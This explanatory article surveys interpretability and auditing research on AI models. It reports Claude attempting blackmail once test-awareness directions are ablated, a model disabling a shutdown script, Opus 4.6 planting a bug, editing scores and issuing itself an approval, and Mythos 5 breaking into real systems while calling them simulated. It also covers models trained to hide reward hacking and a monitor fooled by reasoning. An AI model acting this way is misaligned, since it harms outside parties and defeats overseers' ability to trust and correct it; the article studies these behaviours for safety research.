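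### The blackmail test

In the staged blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email. It learns that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. The J-lens listed words such as "leverage" and "scandal" while Claude read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" while it read the shutdown announcement. The lists for early parts of the prompt also included "fake" and "fictional".

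To test whether this recognition affected Claude's behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues collected 28 words and word-pieces that suggested an artificial situation, such as "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark". Each had appeared in the J-lens's top 20 somewhere in the six versions of the prompt. The researchers removed the directions for these words at every token throughout the middle layers, and ran each version 30 times with and without this removal.

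| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude states that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Claude attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The blackmail rate with the ablation is 13/180, or 7.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson) for the true rate would be 4.3% to 12.0%. For zero attempts in 180 runs, the upper limit of the same interval is 2.1%. If the ablation had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts being in the ablated runs would be about 1 in 10,000.

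The runs aren't fully independent, though, because each prompt supplied 30 of them. A common correction is

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number per prompt and ρ is how strongly runs on the same prompt resemble each other. With an assumed ρ of 0.1, the 180 runs count as about 46, and the interval widens to roughly 3% to 18%. We can also treat each prompt as a single observation. The strongest possible result would then be a rise on all six, which would happen by chance one time in 64 if rises and falls were equally likely. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the ablation raised the blackmail rate on these prompts, but it gives only a rough idea of how large the effect would be in other scenarios.

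Claude still didn't attempt blackmail in 167 of the 180 ablated runs. In most of them it reasoned that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation. The result fits Claude having two reasons to decline, either of which was enough, since removing one would then usually change nothing. Claude's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of why it declined, but the low blackmail rate means the suspicion the researchers removed wasn't the only thing preventing blackmail. Some suspicion may also have remained along directions that the 28 words didn't cover.

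Another possible explanation is that removing these directions weakened Claude's recognition of wrongdoing as well as its recognition of a test. The listed words "fake", "sham" and "fals" can describe dishonest conduct as well as a staged test. In a separate audit, "fake" appeared on the J-lens's list as Claude Opus 4.6 was about to insert a bug that it would then pretend to have found.

### The same question with other directions

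Anthropic had already run a similar experiment on Sonnet 4.5 with 14 directions that it found in other ways, and with random ones for comparison. Ten of the 14 were sparse autoencoder features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. The other four were differences between activations on paired prompts, such as a prompt stating that the assistant was being tested and one stating that it was talking to a user. Anthropic steered the model away from each direction in turn, on three sets of scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave.

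| Scenarios | Stated suspicion without steering | Misconduct without steering | Highest misconduct with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 staged temptations, such as deleting evidence | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first set, most of the directions produced misconduct in at most 5% of cases, and some produced none. The 8–9% rate is the highest of 14 results, so it is probably an overestimate even for the best direction. But chance is unlikely to explain that rate. Anthropic steered along ten random autoencoder features of the same length as the other directions. These reduced stated suspicion by less and produced no misconduct on the 100 prompts.

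This comparison makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. Some directions may still have combined suspicion with ethics, though Anthropic thought this less likely because the prompt pairs didn't mention good or bad behaviour and the features didn't appear to represent ethics.

The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the first set of scenarios and over 40% of the second. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often, even with its suspicion suppressed. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same steering and sometimes misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Later training apparently improved Claude's behaviour in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests.

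In longer simulated conversations, steering away from the feature for fake or suspicious content led Claude to train a model on user data marked "Do Not Use". Claude wrote that this violated the policy and did it anyway, which counts against the idea that it misbehaved in this case only because it no longer noticed the wrongdoing. Across these conversations, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and didn't pursue harmful goals of its own.

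In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of research strategy, Nanda was impressed that such a simple method worked. He said that subtracting one prompt's activations from another's had achieved what years of trying to understand models completely had not. But in the longer conversations, one of the two directions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour came from a sparse autoencoder, so the more elaborate method contributed too.

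### A "persona" behind broad misbehaviour

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used steering in both directions to study emergent misalignment. Earlier work had found this effect in GPT-4o, where training the model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The OpenAI researchers got the same result by training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

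To find what caused the retrained GPT-4o to give malicious answers, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original and retrained models on 44 test prompts and picked the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most after retraining. They then steered the original model towards each of these features and kept the ten that most increased malicious answers. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

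The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character. Steering the retrained models away from it suppressed their misbehaviour. The second result is more convincing because the researchers had picked the feature out of 1,000 for its effect in the first test, so that effect was likely to look large. Picking it that way did not guarantee that subtracting it would reduce misbehaviour in a different model.

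The researchers think GPT-4o had learned many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious character makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthens that character and makes its other behaviour more likely too. Some independent evidence supports this. When the researchers rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes included references to adopting a persona, such as a "bad boy".

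But a single persona doesn't explain everything. Steering towards the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which a sarcasm feature did increase. No retrained model's misbehaviour exactly matched what any one feature produced. Training on ordinary human-written text also led to some malicious answers, mostly from models that were becoming incoherent. The toxic persona feature was not very active in those models, so the same kind of bad answer can have different causes.

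Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in the training data. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model gave no malicious answers in the tests. Those answers first appeared when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature could serve as an early warning, but the researchers had found it by studying models that already misbehaved. They don't know whether the whole method would find the cause of a problem that nobody had noticed.

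### Changing the state through training

Counterfactual reflection training, the technique that made Claude Haiku 4.5 more honest about an invented software bug, is another way to test the link between internal states and behaviour. Researchers train the model so that it produces different activations itself, rather than editing them by hand. This avoids some of the problems with unnatural activations, but those problems can return if researchers test the result with an ablation.

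Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 at a random turn in each of 10,000 tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on its answers. They gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude to use in writing these answers, then removed the principles from the training examples.

One test was about the invented bug, and the other had 100 role-plays in which hidden instructions told the model to deceive users, for example by exaggerating a legal risk to earn more fees. Nobody asked the model to reflect in either test, but words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent on the J-lens's lists before the model had written anything. The researchers then removed the directions for the more prominent words that matched a list of terms about ethics and reflection. Both tests are scored from 0 to 1, and higher means less honest.

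| Test | Model | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | Before training | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Invented bug | After training | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | Before training | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden instructions | After training | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the invented bug, ablating the directions reversed most of the improvement but did not affect the untrained model, so those directions mattered mainly to what training had added.

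On the hidden instructions, training lowered the score by 0.33, and ablation reversed 0.18 of this, or a little over half. But ablation also made the untrained model worse by 0.10. It therefore shrank the trained model's advantage over the untrained one from 0.33 to 0.25, which by this measure means that only about a quarter of the benefit depended specifically on the removed directions. The rest may depend on concepts that weren't on the list, or on changes that the J-lens doesn't detect.

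### When several explanations fit

Even when an intervention succeeds, more than one explanation may fit the result. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards for explaining a network allow only one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could check every possible part. One had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

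XOR is a useful test because there is more than one way to compute it. A network could check that at least one of the inputs, A and B, is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answer 1 if it finds either.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
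| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers can't determine which method the network uses from its outputs, but they might be able to from its intermediate steps. They can take the activations that supposedly represent "A or B" on one input, insert them while the network processes another input, and check whether the output changes as the first method predicts. The share of correct predictions measures how well the method matches the network, where 1 is a perfect score.

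Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate methods on their network, and each reached a perfect score at several places in it. When they instead looked first for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, they found many, and each had several valid interpretations.

These networks are tiny, and the result doesn't show how many rival explanations exist for a behaviour of Claude's. A large model performs more varied tasks, which could rule out more explanations, but it also has far more places where a rival explanation could fit. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that in language models too, a mechanism that passes a causal test may be only one of several that produce a behaviour. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that researchers can control the behaviour, or that the same intervention will work on another model.

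### Stricter tests

Researchers can accept several explanations as long as each one makes correct predictions or helps control the model. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who need a single explanation use stricter criteria or require it to pass several different kinds of test.

Mohapatra and Bassett tested whether they could predict how changing one attention head affects a later one. They made small changes to the first head, recorded how the later head responded, and built a table for predicting its response to other changes. They did this twice for each prompt, once with the model reading one fact and once after an edit had made it read another. They then changed a fact in the first head's output and predicted the effect on the later head. Compared with averaging the two tables, using the table for the fact the model was currently reading reduced squared error by 53.6% in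 Gemma 2 9B but only 5.0% in Qwen3 14B. A simple test of whether the head mattered would not have shown how much knowing the current fact improved predictions in each model.

For evaluation awareness, different methods give results that support one another. Researchers found the relevant directions with the J-lens, a sparse autoencoder and pairs of prompts, and suppressing directions from each source increased misconduct in at least some tests. But all these methods could still have picked up something that usually accompanies suspicion of being tested. A stricter experiment would fix the directions and the strength in advance, use new scenarios, and compare the effect with the effect of removing words about dishonesty that have nothing to do with tests. If blackmail increased only when the words about tests were removed, it would be much harder to argue that the ablation had worked by weakening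 Claude's ethics.

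## Can these tools find a motive the model does not state?

Researchers who suppressed Claude's suspicion of being tested knew in advance what to look for. Someone who audits a new model may not know whether it has a hidden motive. If the audit finds nothing, the model may be fine or the auditor may have missed something. Researchers therefore practise on model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. Because they know what the flaw is, they can count how often an auditor finds it and compare tools.

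### The auditing game

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a separate model that scores answers by how much people would like them. The scores contain errors, and a chatbot can learn to exploit these errors instead of giving better answers. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do this and hide it. They asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with the model.

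Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe how it acquired its motive. Its training began with documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others could do damage, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases without admitting it.

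The remaining five biases served as a check. A model that acts on those too has probably learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than 47 separate habits. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and found the same behavior.

The game compared auditors who could only query the model with auditors who could also look inside it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the motive. One successful method was to check which sparse autoencoder features were active in the model. But the autoencoder's training text included the Oxford documents, and Anthropic says such tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data.

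Marks and colleagues also tried taking the model out of its usual role. When the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4% when it completed a third-person description of an assistant with strange habits. Both techniques almost always failed on the Llama version after its developers trained it not to confess.

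An autoencoder made for the original Llama model still had a feature that activated when the flawed version acted on its biases, such as adding needless decimals or recommending films. In the original model, though, this feature responded mainly to technical topics such as chemistry, so an auditor might not have guessed what it meant. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues don't know whether finding it would have helped anyone win the game.

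### Auditing without the training data

A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers replaced the teams with AI agents that could start fresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the motive in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

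Like the human auditors, these agents depended on the training data. They could win with an autoencoder trained on the Oxford documents but failed with one that wasn't. The autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text. That would be a serious weakness in a real audit, where the relevant text might be extremely rare or nonexistent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this route by training both an autoencoder and an NLA on general text alone. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game. To win, the auditor had to establish that the audited model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, and listing the habits wasn't enough.

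Auditors who had the NLA but no access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time. Auditors without the NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate and ran the NLA on the reply. Some of the NLA's descriptions referred to the behaviour as an example of known reward model biases. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the chocolate to the model's other habits.

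The researchers had help that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. Earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the model, so they trained the NLA there. When they trained NLAs two-thirds of the way through the model, the NLAs' output mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The NLA also started as a copy of the flawed model, which had learned from the Oxford documents.

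When auditors could search the text that included those documents, the NLA did not help. They typically searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Adding the data from later training made them less successful, because they wrongly assumed the problem had started in that data and mostly searched there. In that case, the NLA raised the success rate.

### What a 12 to 15% success rate is worth

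An auditor can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 46% |
| 12% | 47% | 92% |
| 15% | 56% | 96% |

Raising the success rate per attempt from 3% to 15% would make 20 independent attempts almost certain to find the motive, when they would otherwise probably miss it. Real attempts are not independent, though, and someone still has to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. At 13% per attempt, four independent attempts would include a correct one 43% of the time. The July 2025 project pooled many agents to reach 42%, partly because single agents tended to fixate on their early guesses.

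A tool with a low success rate is still useful if the hard part is thinking of the right explanation, because once the tool suggests it, an auditor can test it by other means.

A failed attempt, on the other hand, says very little. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a hidden motive, and the method never raises a false alarm. After one failed attempt at a 15% success rate, the probability is

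(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) = 46%

The method may also flag harmless models, so audits need to include some. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, using Anthropic's own auditing methods. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is a good result, but the sample was very small and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

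### J-lens readings of two flawed models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test of the J-lens on the model from the auditing game. Gurnee and colleagues read the lens at the start of the model's replies to prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", a request for a banana bread recipe, and "Tell me about yourself". The words "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 in the middle layers, even when the prompt had nothing to do with the biases. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a version of the model without the hidden motive. Neither word appeared when they used the logit lens on the model with the motive.

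This is good evidence that the training left a trace the J-lens can detect. It is weaker evidence that an auditor would have discovered the motive, because the researchers already knew the motive when they chose which words to count. Most of the words on the list were ordinary, such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant". An auditor who noticed "bias" might have thought of prejudice rather than errors in a reward model.

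The other model came from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who had studied reward hacking (getting a high score on a task without doing it as intended). Gurnee and colleagues used 40 ordinary coding requests to compare the model at four stages of its training. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared in the J-lens's top 10. The signal was strongest when they made the reply begin with "I".

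| Stage | What the training had done | Deception-related words at "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary training only | Almost none |
| After documents | Added texts describing ways to cheat on coding tasks | Many |
| After coding practice | Taught the model to cheat, which also led to wider misbehaviour | Most |
| After safety training | Improved its behaviour in chat, but not in coding work as an agent | Fewer, but still well above the baseline |

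One request was for a program to check credit card numbers, with no test to cheat on. The baseline's list contained "code" and "request", while the lists for the three later stages contained "fraud" and "deliberately". The lens could therefore show that something was wrong after safety training, when the model already behaved well in chat. But it showed nothing wrong at any stage on prompts that didn't involve coding, so an auditor would have had to try a coding task.

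The second row shows that the words appeared after the model had trained only on descriptions of cheating, before the coding practice that taught it to cheat. This makes them harder to interpret, because they may mean that the model associated itself with deception rather than that it intended to deceive this user. An auditor who took them as a sign of intent could accuse a model of deception when it had only learned about cheating.

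The J-lens also gives an AI auditor less information than an NLA does. Gurnee and colleagues had an AI auditor assess 18 claims about six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6. On four transcripts, it did about as well with the J-lens as with an NLA. In another transcript, the user asked for an odd number, but the model gave an even one after reading that even numbers earned a reward. The auditor scored 4.5 out of 10 on this transcript with the J-lens and 10 with the NLA. The J-lens had listed "reward", but the auditor considered the evidence too weak to say what the model was thinking. The comparison favoured the NLA because the correct answers came from an earlier study that used one.

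### Internal tools against well-designed questions

Finding out which auditing tools work best in general requires testing them on more than one or two flawed models. AuditBench provides 56 such models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues taught the models each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two kinds of training to stop them from disclosing it.

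The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having it write user messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
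| Writing the start of its reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering it towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the internal tools (two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and activation oracles) did as well as the three questioning methods with a helper. On models with the weaker training against confessing, the internal tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the model had learned its behaviour from documents, but left it at about 34% if the model had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools slightly lowered the average success rate.

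Steering towards honesty did the most harm because it often made models report faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on those faults. In other cases, the auditor had a good clue and didn't use it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only worked for the test cases. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for that kind of cheating.

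The questioning methods relied heavily on the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts and ran them all. Without it, they scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat alone. In two-thirds of the attempts where the auditor could have the model continue raw text, the auditor never did so. The benchmark therefore partly measures how much work the researchers put into making each tool easy to use.

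On some behaviours, reading the model's internal states worked almost as well as the best questioning methods. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The auditor discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, but in 8 with the autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 with the best questioning methods. None of the internal tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. The autoencoder, logit lens and oracle all read activations from 50 general prompts, where the behaviour may never have come up. When the auditor had the model write user messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

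AuditBench is strong evidence that auditors should ask well-designed questions before relying on these internal tools. However, it didn't test the J-lens or NLAs, and it covers what a model does rather than why. In the auditing game, the NLA barely increased the number of odd habits that auditors found, but it helped them discover what the habits had in common. Internal readings may be more useful for finding a motive than for finding the behaviour it produces.

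### Are planted flaws easier to read than natural ones?

Training a model on one narrow topic can leave unusually clear traces in its activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes 33 model organisms whose activations differed from the original models' even on unrelated text. An AI auditor could often work out the purpose of the training from these differences. The researchers think the traces are artificially strong, because developers normally train models on many topics and goals at once.

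In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects how easily tools can find a model's quirks. They gave small models three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They taught each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Large differences in how easily a tool found the quirk were therefore unlikely to come from how often it appeared.

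The differences were large for activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the J-lens. The most realistic method changed part of the model's original training data, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else. Models trained this way were usually among the hardest to read. Even with the same quirk and the same method, generating the training data differently made the quirk easier or harder to find.

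Quirks were even harder to find when a model learned them by imitating another flawed model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models that had learned it directly. The difference may be because the imitating models learned from fairly normal answers instead of unnatural training texts. Mixing in unrelated data, which *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends for making model organisms more realistic, had no consistent effect.

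These were models of about a billion parameters with trivial quirks, so the percentages may not apply to a model like Claude. But the results make it risky to generalise from one model organism, and the 12 to 15% success rate for NLAs comes from only one. That model had also trained on documents that named and explained its motive, and the reward-hacking model had trained on documents about cheating. A motive that developed without such documents might not match any convenient words that a J-lens or an NLA could find.

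Planted flaws can also be unusually hard to find, because researchers often train the model to hide them. Before such training, AuditBench models that had learned their flaws from documents disclosed them on about 51% of test prompts, and those that had learned from conversations did so on about 9%. The stronger version of this training reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%. A model might not have learned to hide a flaw that arose naturally, so ordinary questions could reveal it more easily than in these tests.

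Szablewski and colleagues generally got their best results by subtracting the activations of the original, clean model from those of the flawed one. This comparison is harder to make in a real audit. A developer could use an earlier version of its model, but that version might already have the flaw.

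## What have internal readings explained about real misbehaviour by agents?

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in other languages, and Claude Mythos 5 entered a security company's database. Nobody deliberately introduced either behaviour, so researchers investigating such cases have no known answer to check their diagnosis against. They can study the transcript of what the model read, wrote and did, rerun the model from any point with something changed, and read its activations. Internal readings led Anthropic to the cause of the language fault. In the most serious incidents of 2026, internal readings contributed much less than transcripts and reruns did.

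### Faults found before release

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. The clearest success was tracing a language fault to training data, because anyone can inspect that data without trusting an NLA. The NLA shortened the search, though searching directly for training examples with mismatched languages might also have worked.

In other audited transcripts, Opus 4.6 misled the people it was working for. It planted the software bug that it pretended to find, edited scores, replaced a tool's result without saying so, and issued itself an approval. The record of its actions shows all of this, but it is less informative about whether the model understood that it was misleading anyone. A model that replaces a tool's result, for example, may have thought the result was an error.

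The J-lens reading of "fake" just before the bug is evidence against the explanation that the model made an honest mistake and covered it up later, although the word is ambiguous. Readings from an audit of the earlier Opus 4.5 indicated that the model had recognised some search results as false without saying so. It may have been hiding this, or it may not have considered it relevant.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a small group of customers in April 2026, sometimes took improper actions to finish difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions of it hid what they were doing, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The model's system card describes features that were active while it broke rules, and reports a link between positive emotion and destructive actions, which is more surprising than a link with desperation or anger would have been. The link doesn't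 show that the model enjoyed the damage, because the features may have represented someone else's emotion.

### A case that needed no internal tools

Some alarming behaviour has a simpler explanation that researchers can find without reading activations. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind investigated an experiment in which models appeared to protect themselves. While working through maths problems, a model was told that its computer would shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script.

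The DeepMind researchers read the model's written reasoning, which was mostly about completing the task. They suspected that the prompt gave it two conflicting instructions, to solve all the problems and to allow the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. When they reworded the prompt to give the shutdown priority, the model stopped interfering.

A model determined to survive would have had no reason to give up because of a clearer instruction, so this is good evidence against self-preservation in that experiment. The evidence is also causal, because rewording a prompt is an intervention, like ablation, though it doesn't push activations into an unnatural range. Rewording also takes little work, so an investigator should try it before training an NLA.

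### Four intrusions during cybersecurity tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems belonging to outside organisations. All four happened during exercises that asked a model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run.

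Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In its written reasoning, Claude regularly called the internet a simulation, so the company judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models. By September it had changed its mind, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

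The new diagnosis was that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way that let them carry on, and had been reckless about harm. Anthropic's researchers reached it by reading the transcripts, pausing them to ask the models questions, rerunning the models from edited transcripts, and reading their activations.

For the last of these, they used NLAs and the template lens, or T-lens. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large set of texts. A high score for "perhaps" means the model's state resembles its usual state before "perhaps", whether or not the model writes the word. Like the J-lens, the T-lens gives scores for single words.

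Anthropic put the most trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience with them. Both can mislead if the model's account of why it acted is mistaken or dishonest. Reruns and internal readings don't depend on that account, but Anthropic found them more sensitive to technical choices and harder to interpret.

### Mythos 5 and the "simulated" internet

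In the worst of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked a login, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

Mythos 5 kept writing that this was part of a simulation. To find out whether it could have recognised that the system was real, Anthropic's researchers showed each tool result from the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged only 1% that way. It had treated 72% as part of a simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

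The model could therefore recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently during the task. Some of the difference may have come from asking the fresh copies directly whether each result was real. But that can't explain why Mythos 5 called so many of the same results simulated.

Its answers to questions also changed as the task went on. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published, it almost never did. It also admitted possible harm more often (27% of cases compared with 13%) when the researchers described its answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. This suggests that its answers depended partly on who would see them.

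The researchers used the reruns to test what would have changed the model's behaviour. They edited a tool result, just before the model committed to its plan, to make the internet look more real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took the next step towards its plan about 45% of the time, as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the package as planned, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs.

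In another set of reruns, the researchers inserted a reminder that the model should only touch systems named in the task. They varied how many turns the model worked between the reminder and a harmful action.

| Turns after the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model could follow the rule, but a few turns of its own activity often overrode it. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects it contributed to the biased reasoning. An instruction at the start may therefore be a weak safeguard when an agent works for thousands of turns.

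### What the internals added for Mythos 5

Reading Mythos 5's activations might have revealed whether it privately doubted that the internet was simulated. Its written reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that something was real. Anthropic didn't count cases where the nearby text contained the word "real" or questioned the simulation, because the NLA might have been repeating that text.

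The T-lens gave a similar but weaker result. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The model hadn't written any such words in those sentences.

Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. There are several other possible explanations. Most of the tool results Mythos 5 had been reading came from real systems and looked real, so its activations could contain that information even if it didn't affect the model's behaviour. "Real" may also just have meant "working". One NLA description mentioned a real payment page, which could mean that the page had loaded properly. The hedging words may have reflected doubt about whether the next step would succeed.

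A control could have ruled out some of these explanations by measuring how often NLA descriptions mention real systems when Claude takes such actions in an actual simulation. If that rate is also 19%, the mentions aren't evidence of hidden doubts. Anthropic's assessment doesn't give the rate. It also reports no experiment that suppressed or strengthened the suspected doubt to see whether the model behaved differently. The readings are therefore evidence about what Mythos 5 represented, but not about whether those representations affected the attack.

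The researchers also ran the NLA on 2,430 answers in which the model said its actions were harmless. In 103 of them, or 4%, the descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". An answer counted only if this signal appeared on at least 10 tokens in at least three of five sets of descriptions, so it was probably not a random NLA error. But the model was writing an argument for why it could continue, so the descriptions may simply have summarised the text, as Anthropic points out.

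The diagnosis of Mythos 5 would be almost the same without any internal readings. The fresh copies showed that the model misread evidence it could recognise, and the reruns showed that stronger evidence didn't stop it. The internal readings are relevant to a narrower question, whether the model was dishonest as well as biased, but they don't answer it.

The written reasoning could also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested an existing monitor on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat them as if nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

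### A model that stopped by luck

The second incident involved an unnamed research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The computer it was supposed to attack shut down partway through the exercise. While looking for that computer, the model reached the internet and used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether it was real. The model concluded that it was in a complete replica, and later broke into an unrelated organisation's system. When it recognised a real company's name, it declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

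From the transcript alone, this model seems mistaken but responsible, but when the researchers restarted it from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The rate fell to zero when they replaced the company's name with an invented one, so the evidence that the company was real did matter. When they started the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, it stopped every time.

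In another set of reruns, the researchers told the model that it could end the task without penalty if a technical failure had made it impossible. The model then gave up in every run within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The original instructions hadn't given it a clear way to stop, so it may have carried on with the attack partly because it was stuck with an impossible task.

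In the original transcript, after the model had established that its internet access was real, the NLA's descriptions consistently suggested that it was rationalising its decision to continue. This is more specific than the result for Mythos 5 because it identifies a moment when the model had the right information and carried on anyway. However, the model's written reasoning at that point also argued that its next action was defensible, so the descriptions may again just summarise the text. The internal readings gave no sign that the model was hiding doubts elsewhere in its reasoning.

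The researchers also asked the model whether it would go ahead if it were certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it continued with the task, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA detected a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 (4.8%), and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

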